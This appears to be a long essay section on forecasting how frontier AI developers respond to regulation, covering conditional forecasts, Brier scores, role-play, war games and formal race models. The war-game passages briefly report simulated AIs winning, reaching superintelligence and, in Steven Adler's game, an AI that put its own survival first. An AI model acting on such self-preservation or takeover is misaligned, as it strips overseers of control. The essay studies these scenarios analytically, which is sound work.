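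Here too, supporters of the selection argument could reply that refusing the Pentagon may have been good business, if it helped Anthropic recruit researchers and win cautious customers. But almost any costly decision can be explained this way afterwards. To keep the argument testable, its supporters would have to work out beforehand which choice is more profitable, and accept it as evidence against them if a company chooses otherwise.

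### When culture improves a forecast

Culture matters more when a company has slack, meaning money and time it doesn't need to survive. The pulp mills with profitable parent companies could afford ambitious managers, while small trucking companies mostly could not. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, in a working paper on social licence, observed that companies will take unprofitable environmental measures, but only up to a point. Alphabet and Meta have the most slack of any frontier developers. Slack lets leaders act on whatever they believe, so it doesn't make these two companies the most cautious. Meta had enough slack to refuse the European code and to keep models out of Europe. A forecaster therefore has to know both what the leaders want and how much they can spend on it.

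Culture also has more influence when rules are vague. A forecaster can predict without studying culture that a large developer will publish the safety framework that SB 53 requires. To predict how much the framework will promise, it helps to study the views of the company's leaders and safety staff. Differences between companies should shrink when an authority sets a numerical limit and a deadline, as British Columbia did for chlorinated compounds.

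Staff have more influence when they are hard to replace, and AI may be changing which staff those are. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and managers were looking for people with judgement and independence. If this continues, executives may worry less about a protest by junior engineers than they would have in 2018. A letter signed by 30 senior people who direct the agents might be a stronger signal than one with 1,000 names, and the departure of a few of those people could do more damage.

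Internal agreement affects both the direction of a forecast and how confident it should be. A company's past positions are a fairly good guide to its next one when leaders, staff and owners want the same thing, but when they are divided, the response may depend on who is in charge at the time. OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-like access, while other people had to negotiate the terms and protect the company's secrets, so the gap between the promise and the terms should not have been very surprising. For a divided company, a probability near 50% often reflects the uncertainty better than a confident guess in either direction.

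For many forecasts, studying a firm's culture and internal agreement is not worth the effort. Nearly all developers will meet a clear legal deadline if missing it would lose them a market, and almost none will stop training alone for a year while their rivals continue, whatever their employees think. Culture is more useful for predicting what a developer will do about a near miss that falls just outside the law's definition of an incident. No rule then requires a report, reporting has only modest downsides, and the decision may rest with a handful of people whose views are partly on the public record.

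## Asking forecasters conditional questions

People who have studied a firm's finances, legal exposure and culture still have to turn what they know into a probability. One way is to ask several forecasters for conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome if another event happens. A policymaker deciding whether to support a bill can use them to compare what firms are likely to do with and without it.

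### Paired questions

In a paired question, a forecaster gives two probabilities for the same response, one if a measure passes and one, the baseline, if it does not. For example, a forecaster might see a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI will give outside evaluators its next major model before release if the Massachusetts bill becomes law, and a 55 per cent chance if the bill fails.

The two answers have to fit the forecaster's other beliefs. If the forecaster gives the bill a 20 per cent chance of passing, the overall chance of early access must be 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 55, or 58 per cent. If the forecaster says 50 per cent when asked directly, at least one of the four estimates is wrong.

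The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes conditional questions in pairs. In Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 forecasters estimated when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive. They expected it in May 2030 if three labs had constrained their models' capabilities, and in April 2028 if not. The labs did not, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. In Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, 12 forecasters expected AI that could develop AI software to arrive about 15 months later if the US restricted compute than if it did not. The US did not, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed restrictions, and nobody can check whether it was right.

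When forecasters predict what firms would do if a measure passes and if it fails, only one of the two forecasts can be scored. For ambitious measures, it is usually the one for the case where the measure fails. If 100 bills each had a 7 per cent chance of passing, only about seven of the forecasts of what firms would do under them would be scored. Forecasters therefore have the least practice, and the least incentive to try hard, on the forecasts that policymakers care about most.

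### Conditional markets

In a conditional market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the condition is not met. Suppose a share costs 40 cents. If a law passes, the share pays $1 when a certain firm delays its next model and nothing when it does not. If the law does not pass, buyers get their 40 cents back. A trader who puts the chance of a delay under the law at 50 per cent should buy, because the share is worth 50 cents on average if the law passes. Trading should therefore push the price towards the probability of a delay given the law.

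This works less well for unlikely laws. If the law has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the trader's expected profit is 5 per cent of 10 cents, or half a cent on 40 cents that may be tied up for a year. A savings account could easily pay more, so traders may leave a wrong price uncorrected.

A conditional market can resolve as "N/A" if its condition fails. This happened to Manifold's *If Harris is elected, will there be an executive order or legislation*, a market about AI policy before the 2026 midterms, after Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election.

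A similar Metaculus question, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, asked whether companies would still have to report their largest models to the federal government at the end of 2025. The 35 forecasters put the chance at 29.2 per cent. Because Trump won, the forecast can be checked, which is rare for conditional forecasts about AI policy. He revoked the rule, as the forecasters had thought likely.

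### The 2023 workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop in 2023 to find policies that would reduce the risk from AI. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that about 20 people took part, some professional forecasters and the others AI specialists. They began with four scenarios for 2030, listed developments that would push the world towards each, and wrote forecasting questions about the twenty or so developments that mattered most. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the published figures are medians.

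Some of the questions were paired:

| Outcome | Condition | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten leading developers in 2030 | Compute restrictions | 68% | 51% |
| AI agents improve the software that runs them | Rules to stop models from calling themselves | 67% | 90% |
| The same | Those rules and a ban on open-sourcing the strongest models | 60% | 90% |
| US compute restrictions by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe first | 30% | 10% |

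The first row is the closest to a prediction about developers' responses. Some participants reasoned that restrictions would stop the top firms from pulling ahead on compute, which would let other firms stay close. The group thought the restrictions would still slow AI progress enough to outweigh any extra racing.

With five forecasts, the median is the middle person's forecast, so one or two people could have produced most of the gap of 17 percentage points. Aldred also warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more thought or information could easily change them.

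The workshop's figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants expected about four developers to be near the front when AI first transforms the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, with a middle range of two to seven. Yet they gave at least a 50% chance that there would be more than ten leading developers in 2030. Both estimates could be right if their dates or definitions differ enough, but the different groups of five or six people who gave them may have disagreed.

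Participants doubted that governments would act soon. They gave a 15 per cent chance to compute restrictions by 2027, 15 per cent to required reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 7 per cent to compulsory usage-tracking software on chips by 2028. They gave a 16 per cent chance to a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China would open their large training runs to each other.

The forecasters were less pessimistic about the companies. They gave a 50 per cent chance that three of the largest AI labs would issue a joint statement before 2027 committing to constrain the development or deployment of capabilities. They gave Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis each about a 25 per cent chance of publicly taking a stance against AI racing by 2025.

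The forecasters gave an 80 per cent chance to a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030, but the threshold was low: a disaster qualified if it drew a public statement of concern from a leader or senior minister of one of five major powers. They gave a 2 per cent chance to a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is

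(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent and says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who believes 70 and says 90 can expect 0.25.

Several of the workshop's forecasts have now resolved, or nearly have:

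| Forecast | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, for example DeepSeek's V3 | 0.30 |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, under the October 2023 executive order | 0.72 |
| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No: Harris mentioned it in passing | 0.16 |
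| US compute restrictions by 2027 | 15% | None so far | 0.02 if none come |
| Rules to stop models from calling themselves by 2027 | 7% | None so far | 0.005 if none come |

The first three scores average 0.39, which is much worse than answering 50 per cent every time. If the other two events do not happen, the average for all five improves to 0.24, about as good as answering 50 per cent.

But five questions are very few, and this average depends heavily on how one of them is resolved. The executive order required such reporting just five months after the workshop, so the answer was counted as yes. If the question meant a federal rule still in force at the start of 2026, the answer is no, because Trump had revoked the order by then. The forecast would then score 0.02 and the five would average 0.10, which is a good result.

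The paired forecast about a catastrophe and compute restrictions has a similar problem. The United States had not restricted training compute by 2025, but only one of the two probabilities can be scored. If some AI incident had already met the loose definition of a moderate catastrophe, the 30 per cent forecast scores 0.09; otherwise, the 10 per cent forecast scores 0.01. Someone would have to search several governments' statements to find out which forecast to score.

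### How wording decides the joint-statement question

A 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the joint-statement question cannot help or harm the participants' record very much. It is more useful as a lesson in wording. Several events since the workshop have met part of the description:

| Event | One joint text? | Did the companies sign? | What it says about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
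| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No development or deployment of a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its own thresholds |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes | No, their employees did | Asks the US government to help build tools for a slower pace |
| Leaders' statements, 12 September 2026 | No | No | General support for a slower pace |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Promises outside evaluation, which is not itself a limit |

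A strict judge would find that the September endorsements did not settle the question, because they were four separate statements and none committed a company to a particular limit, though a reader of Berkowitz's article might think otherwise. The July letter does not settle it either, because individual employees signed it rather than their companies.

On a generous reading, the workshop's question resolved as "yes" in May 2024, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Seoul commitments. These commitments are the best candidate for a "yes", although few people would call them a slowdown. They commit the companies to hold back a model in extreme circumstances.

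Metaculus read its own version differently. *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) opened the day after Aldred's report came out, with a deadline a year earlier than the workshop's. It asked about a commitment to constrain "their AI's capabilities" and did not mention deployment. Forecasters gave it 0.5 per cent shortly before it closed, and it resolved as "no". The two questions sound almost identical, but a promise to withhold a dangerous model fits the workshop's wording better than Metaculus's.

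Questions about "labs" need to define which companies count. The Manifold question *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs of April 2023, and required three signatories that were frontier labs at the time of the statement. Meta was not on the list, so a statement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would not have counted in 2023, but might have counted later if Meta had become a frontier lab by then.

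Requiring fewer firms to act does not make a question's conditions easier to meet if each firm must do more. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (Metaculus, 2024) required only one company to act, but that company had to pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. At one point 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5 per cent chance. OpenAI paused some of its training eight months after the deadline. If the deadline had been later, people would have argued about whether this met the requirement to pause "all" such runs.

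The question writer can prevent most of these disputes by naming the eligible companies and deciding some awkward cases in advance. For a joint statement, the rules could say that companies must sign the same document, that endorsing another company's essay does not count, and that the document must limit training or delay a release by a stated amount. A second question could cover separate endorsements, which may matter as much to a policymaker.

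### Conditional trees

A well-worded question does not help if it is about something unimportant. A conditional tree is a way to find questions whose answers would change a forecast. It starts with an ultimate question, such as whether most frontier developers will accept binding limits on training by 2030, and branches at earlier events that would make a yes more or less likely. Each branch has its own probability.

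The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that would greatly change their estimate. Each event had to be at least 10 per cent likely, and interviewees could win $1,000 if one of theirs produced a top question. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions.

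Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose a smaller set of questions. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of those. The researchers measured how informative a question was by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. A question therefore scores low if the event it asks about would greatly change the forecast but is very unlikely, or if the event is likely but would not change the forecast.

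The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. The answer to the best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3 per cent of the uncertainty on average. The best popular question reached 0.28 per cent, and one about compute restrictions reached 0.13 per cent. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

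The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because people on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that are interesting in themselves. The scores also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do. Opinions about the best question varied greatly. A separate group of 11 experts, who thought extinction far more likely, gave their highest score, 15 per cent, to a question about whether anyone will have built an aligned general AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave the same question only 0.4 per cent.

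McCaslin and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts. Even superforecasters often gave impossible answers at first, rating extinction together with some earlier event as more likely than extinction overall. Full trees also grow quickly, since four yes-or-no events have 16 combinations, and the researchers asked only the superforecasters to work through them. A policy team with less time could interview three or four people who know a company well, write one or two questions from each interview, and leave out the rest of the tree.

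### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

The gap between the two forecasts in a conditional pair can mislead, because whatever causes a law to pass may also cause firms to change. This is true even if the wording is perfect, the question is important and every forecaster is accurate.

In an invented case, a serious AI accident has a 30 per cent chance. A safety law passes with 60 per cent probability after an accident and 10 per cent otherwise. Firms slow down with 50 per cent probability after an accident and 10 per cent otherwise, whether or not there is a law. Out of 1,000 possible futures:

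| | Law passes | Of these, firms slow down | No law | Of these, firms slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (300) | 180 | 90 | 120 | 60 |
| No accident (700) | 70 | 7 | 630 | 63 |
| Total | 250 | 97 (39%) | 750 | 123 (16%) |

Accurate forecasters should therefore put the chance of a slowdown at 39 per cent if the law passes and 16 per cent if it doesn't. A policymaker could easily conclude that the law makes a slowdown more than twice as likely, but in this example the law has no effect. The forecasts differ because the law's passage suggests that there has been an accident.

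A conditional tree would not reveal the mistake, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal. By their measure, the useless law would remove about 5 per cent of the uncertainty about a slowdown, enough to come second on the superforecasters' list, because it would help predict a slowdown without causing one.

Like accidents, companies' own habits can influence both whether a law passes and what companies do afterwards, since bills that match those habits pass more easily. A forecaster in early 2025 should therefore have expected more safety frameworks in futures with SB 53 than in futures without it, even if the law changed nothing.

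The error can also hide a real effect. Aldred took the workshop's 67 and 90 per cent to mean that stopping models from calling themselves could reduce risk a lot. But governments would be most likely to impose such rules when self-improvement already looked close, which would raise the 67. In that case the rules would do more good than the 23-point gap suggests. The published figures do not separate the two influences, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than 23 points.

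### Ways to get closer to the effect

The most direct remedy is to include the common cause in the question. Forecasters would then estimate the probability that firms slow down in four cases: an accident and a law, an accident but no law, a law but no accident, and neither. In the invented case they would answer 50%, 50%, 10% and 10%, and the law would no longer appear to have an effect. This works only for causes that somebody thought of, and each new one doubles the number of questions. The added event also has to come before the law. Holding constant something that the law itself changes, such as how many safety staff firms hire, would hide part of the law's effect.

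Asking shortly before the decision also helps. A day before a governor signs or vetoes a bill, everybody knows whether there has been an accident, so forecasters cannot infer one from the signature. They could still infer what the governor has heard privately from companies. Asking this late also leaves no time to redesign the bill.

If a lottery decided whether a law took effect, its passage would reveal nothing about accidents or companies, and the difference between the two forecasts would be the law's predicted effect. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen and colleagues, 2011) shows that when a market's prices influence the decision it is about, traders have a reliable reason to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The chance can be very small, but the smaller it is, the larger the payouts must be. Legislatures do not pass safety laws by lottery,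 though a regulator could choose at random which developers to audit first. Forecasters can also look for decisions that were nearly random, such as a bill decided by one vote or a court ruling on a technicality.

Another option is to ask forecasters to estimate the law's effect itself, meaning how much more likely a slowdown would be if the law took effect for reasons unrelated to the firms. The policymaker wants to know this, but nobody can score the answer, because nobody sees the same firm at the same time with and without the law. Forecasters can instead predict a comparison that somebody will be able to make, such as one between developers just above and just below a law's revenue threshold. But with about a dozen frontier developers, there may be only one or two close to the threshold on either side.

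### AI forecasters

Many of these remedies require more questions than people have the patience to answer, which is one reason to consider AI forecasters. They have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, including systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

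Contests in which people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time also suggest that bots have nearly caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points a question, effectively a tie, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August a bot was leading a separate contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings are public.

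ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some of its questions, and Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price it was given. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the market. This criticism matters especially for policy questions, because a question about how Meta would respond to a law that may never pass usually has no market worth copying.

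None of these headline results gives a separate score for conditional questions about policy, so they are weak evidence of how well AI systems would answer them. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) included bots in its combined forecast of 15 per cent, but it is weak evidence too. Its listed date is November 2025, a year after Trump's election and nine months after the reporting rule ended, so the bots only needed to know the news to answer correctly.

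AI systems could be useful here even if they are no more accurate than people. They can give forecasts for all 16 branches of a tree and repeat the exercise every week, and a simple program can check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. But they can mistake a warning sign for a cause as easily as people can, and a model built by Anthropic or OpenAI may give distorted answers about its own developer.

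The Massachusetts bill offers a quick test of conditional forecasts. Before 5 January 2027, human and AI forecasters could predict what each developer will do by the summer if the bill passes with its independent reviews, and what that developer will do otherwise. Half of the forecasts will be void within weeks, once the bill's outcome is known, and the rest will have Brier scores by autumn.

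## Forecasting with role-play, war games, analogies and formal models

A company's response to a bill depends partly on what legislators and rival companies do, and a forecaster who only gives a probability has to imagine all those moves alone. In a role-play, people act out the conflict, each playing a different party, until they reach a decision. Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company, tried this before the government split up its state-owned competitor in 1999. Its executives played the managers of the new companies, but the result was so far from what they expected that they ignored it. One of Contact's managers later said the exercise had "already foretold the future" (Green, 2002, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*).

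### Experiments on real conflicts

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether role-play usually works that well. He described six past conflicts that few people would recognise and listed decisions the parties might have made. Some participants read the description and chose the most likely decision. Others each received a role, read the description and negotiated in groups, usually for an hour or less. In the nurses' dispute, for example, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Green also emailed the material to 558 game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, and 21 sent back forecasts.

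Many of the other results came from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong, who had long promoted role-play as a forecasting method. Most of the role-players were students. The table shows how often each group predicted the real decision.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand money from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
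| A manufacturer proposes a distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company debates buying new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board decides what to do about a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

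Most of the role-playing groups reached the decision that was actually made in every conflict except the artists' protest. The game theorists were more accurate than the role-players only on the drug company, where the board was deciding alone and nobody played the consumers or the regulator. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, looked only at the conflicts in which people with opposing roles met. In those, the role-players were right 61 per cent of the time and the game theorists 28 per cent, about the same as chance.

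This may not have been much of a test of game theory. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts was "not what game theory is good at". Five students who had taken game theory courses rated how well the game theorists' explanations applied the theory, and the average score was 2.2 out of 10. The game theorists may mostly have been using their own judgment. Those with more than ten years' experience were no more accurate than those with fewer than five.

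The game theorists' lead over unaided judgment was also fragile. Green found it statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test treated all the forecasts as independent, although they concerned only six conflicts and each game theorist made several. The lead disappeared in Green's follow-up, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), which used eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. Game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time, students using unaided judgment 32 per cent and role-players 62 per cent. Role-play therefore kept its advantage, though mostly on the same conflicts and with the same researcher.

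### Structured analogies

Asking experts to compare a conflict with similar past ones takes fewer resources than acting it out. In the structured-analogies method, each expert lists similar cases, rates how similar they are and notes which of the possible decisions each case ended in. An administrator uses a fixed rule to turn these notes into a forecast, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case. This keeps experts from listing analogies but still basing the forecast on their first impression.

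In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested the method on eight conflicts. Experts who used it were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for experts who did not. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts may have known more about the subject, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Experts were not more accurate when they worked together.

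The choice of analogies can determine the forecast. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to what they called alarm over man-made global warming. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed". A project that sets out to find past "alarms" may easily collect mostly false ones. In AI policy, comparing developers with chemical companies leads to a more optimistic forecast than comparing them with small trucking firms. Asking people who disagree about regulation to nominate the analogies reduces this problem, as does settling the list before anyone looks up the outcomes.

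### A role-play of the Massachusetts bill

Armstrong's earlier review found role-playing most effective when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. Negotiations over a new safety law fit this description better than a company's private decision about how many safety tests to run. The talks over the Massachusetts bill, for instance, have a few parties, a fixed deadline and a short list of possible outcomes. The legislators could keep the independent reviews, replace them with an audit like the one in Illinois, drop the frontier AI section or fail to agree on a bill.

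A policy team could recruit ten groups, each with people playing the Senate, the House, OpenAI and Anthropic. If seven groups ended with the Illinois audit, the team would have reason to expect that result, but could not conclude that its probability was 70 per cent. The majority of Green's groups was often right, but six conflicts are too few to show how often a majority of a given size is right.

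The written roles can reflect differences between companies. The team could give half the groups a role based on OpenAI's record and the other half a role for an unnamed developer with the same finances. If both halves reached the same decisions, OpenAI's history would probably matter little to this forecast. If not, the team would have to ask whether the history mattered or the players had merely acted out OpenAI's reputation.

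### How AI war games represent companies

War games about AI cover years of events instead of one decision. *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its moves before seeing the others'. A team can take two policy actions and must divide its research effort among the branches of a fixed "technology tree". A facilitator then works out the results, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

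In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), the game's three senior facilitators reflected on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. They reported that races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and that cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) added that players who thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

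The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Players begin in April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

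Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a five-hour game with 11 other people, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to war-game AI superintelligence scenarios* (2025). In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler described rolling dice to decide whether the AI would share human values. The result was an AI that put its own survival first. One person played the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI abilities grew at the speed described in a published scenario.

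### Why the same endings recur

Some results recur largely because of the games' rules. A game that starts with a superhuman coder and a fixed forecast of rapid progress is likely to end in superintelligence. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams race because the designers set out to represent a race. Each team also gets only two policy actions a turn and has to neglect something, so a company may neglect safety only because it has run out of actions.

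Changing a single role can reverse a game's outcome. In one variant of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the players paused development. When China had that role instead, the AIs won easily. Thirty games with the same starting point are therefore more like one experiment repeated 30 times than 30 different tests. The *AI 2027* scenario also drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, so games that start from it cannot independently confirm it.

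The players can also produce a pattern. Past participants in the AI Futures Project's exercise include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They know the subject well, but many have read the same forecasts and arguments about AI races. *Intelligence Rising* also aims to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, and a facilitator who wants to teach that lesson may unintentionally make rulings that reinforce it. The published findings rely on three facilitators' impressions of what recurred, which are weaker evidence than a count of decisions from recorded games.

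A bigger weakness for predicting a particular developer's response is that a team usually acts as a single decision-maker, so it cannot easily reproduce a case where a chief executive promises access to outside evaluators and the company's lawyers then narrow it. Some games do give companies different characters. In Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*, the head of one fictional AI company is a diplomat's child who wants to serve American intelligence agencies, and the head of another once exposed a flaw in a bank's website. But these people are invented, and their choices are only as informative as their descriptions.

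In other exercises, no one plays a developer. In those described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members after criminals had exploited a fictional model called FlowGPT. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players formed a committee of the US National Security Council. Such exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but the scenario's writers decide what the companies do.

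No AI war game has a track record like that of Green's role-plays, because most of the events these games portray have not happened. Organisers could build a track record by adding near-term decisions, such as whether a company will sign a particular pledge by spring, and writing down each group's answer before the outcome is known.

### A race model, step by step

A formal model has exact assumptions, so anyone can change one and work out what follows. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The AI avoids disaster with probability equal to the winning team's s.

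A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, while staying behind would give it (1 − e)s. The follower therefore cuts its safety if

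s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If e is 0.5, the risk falls to 60 per cent. Dario Amodei's argument that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China has the same structure.

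More teams make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the average risk rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. Information can also add to the danger, because knowing that a rival is close behind removes the leader's reason to be careful. If two such teams did not know even their own capabilities, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk would be 50 per cent rather than 67.

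In the model, every team has the same enmity, e. If two teams' enmities differ, the calculation still works, but the leader's choice of safety depends on the follower's e rather than its own. A leader that would be happy for its rival to win still cuts its safety to 0.2 if the rival cannot bear to lose. A forecaster who studied only the leading company's attitude to risk would miss this.

The result also depends on the strong assumptions that safety always slows a team down, that there is only one winner, and that nobody can negotiate or regulate. Customers who pay for reliable models would weaken the first assumption.

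### Adding a regulator, and firms that differ

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luis Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, examines when regulation would help. In its model, companies meet in pairs, and each either takes safety precautions or skips them. A company that skips them works k times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Over time, companies copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff.

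When the prize for winning is far larger than ordinary earnings, two careful companies get 0.5 each. A company that skips precautions gets (1 − p)k against a careful one, which gets nothing, and (1 − p)k/2 against another that skips them. Skipping precautions spreads if p is below 1 − 1/(3k), but the companies would all do better being careful if p is above 1 − 1/k. With k = 1.5, private and common interests conflict when the risk, p, is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, the companies do better by taking the risk, but their payoffs exclude harm to anyone else.

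An extension with invented figures shows how companies would respond to inspections. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent, and inspectors catch a company skipping precautions with probability q and take away its winnings. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless has an expected payoff of 0.5625(1 − q) if it skips precautions and 0.25 if it takes them. If every company cares only about winning, they all skip precautions until q passes 56 per cent, and above that they all comply.

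Now suppose four companies value safety differently. They count skipping precautions as a loss of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively, an average of 0.175. The table shows how many skip precautions, alongside the predictions for identical companies.

| Chance of being caught | Four firms that care only about winning | Four firms with average concern | Four different firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
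| 10% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 30% | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policymaker who used the average would expect a 30 per cent chance of being caught to be enough to make companies take precautions, but two companies would still skip them. Those two are also faster, so one of them is likely to win the race if it avoids both an accident and the inspectors. For this kind of risk, the least careful capable company matters more than the average one.

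The companies' beliefs about one another also affect what they do. If the third company knows that its rival will skip precautions, it expects to gain nothing from being careful and 0.2625 from skipping them too. Subtracting the 0.2 it loses by skipping them still leaves a gain of 0.0625, so it skips them. The fourth company still takes precautions. One careless company can therefore change the behaviour of a moderately careful one without affecting a very careful one, which is a more specific prediction than "developers weaken their safeguards when rivals do". To apply it to real companies, a forecaster would have to estimate how much each one values safety, and the model provides no way to do that.

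### Simulating companies with language models

Language models can play the parts in a role-play or game thousands of times at little cost. In *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had them play AI developers, regulators and users under different regulatory conditions, and compared the results with a mathematical model of the same game. The language models chose to trust and cooperate less often than the equations predicted. The results also depended on which language model the researchers used.

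That comparison shows how language models differ from a theory of developers, not whether the models behave like developers. If GPT plays a careless company and Mistral's model plays a careful one from the same instructions, a forecaster learns how the two models differ. Validating such a simulation would require comparing its predictions with real companies' decisions.

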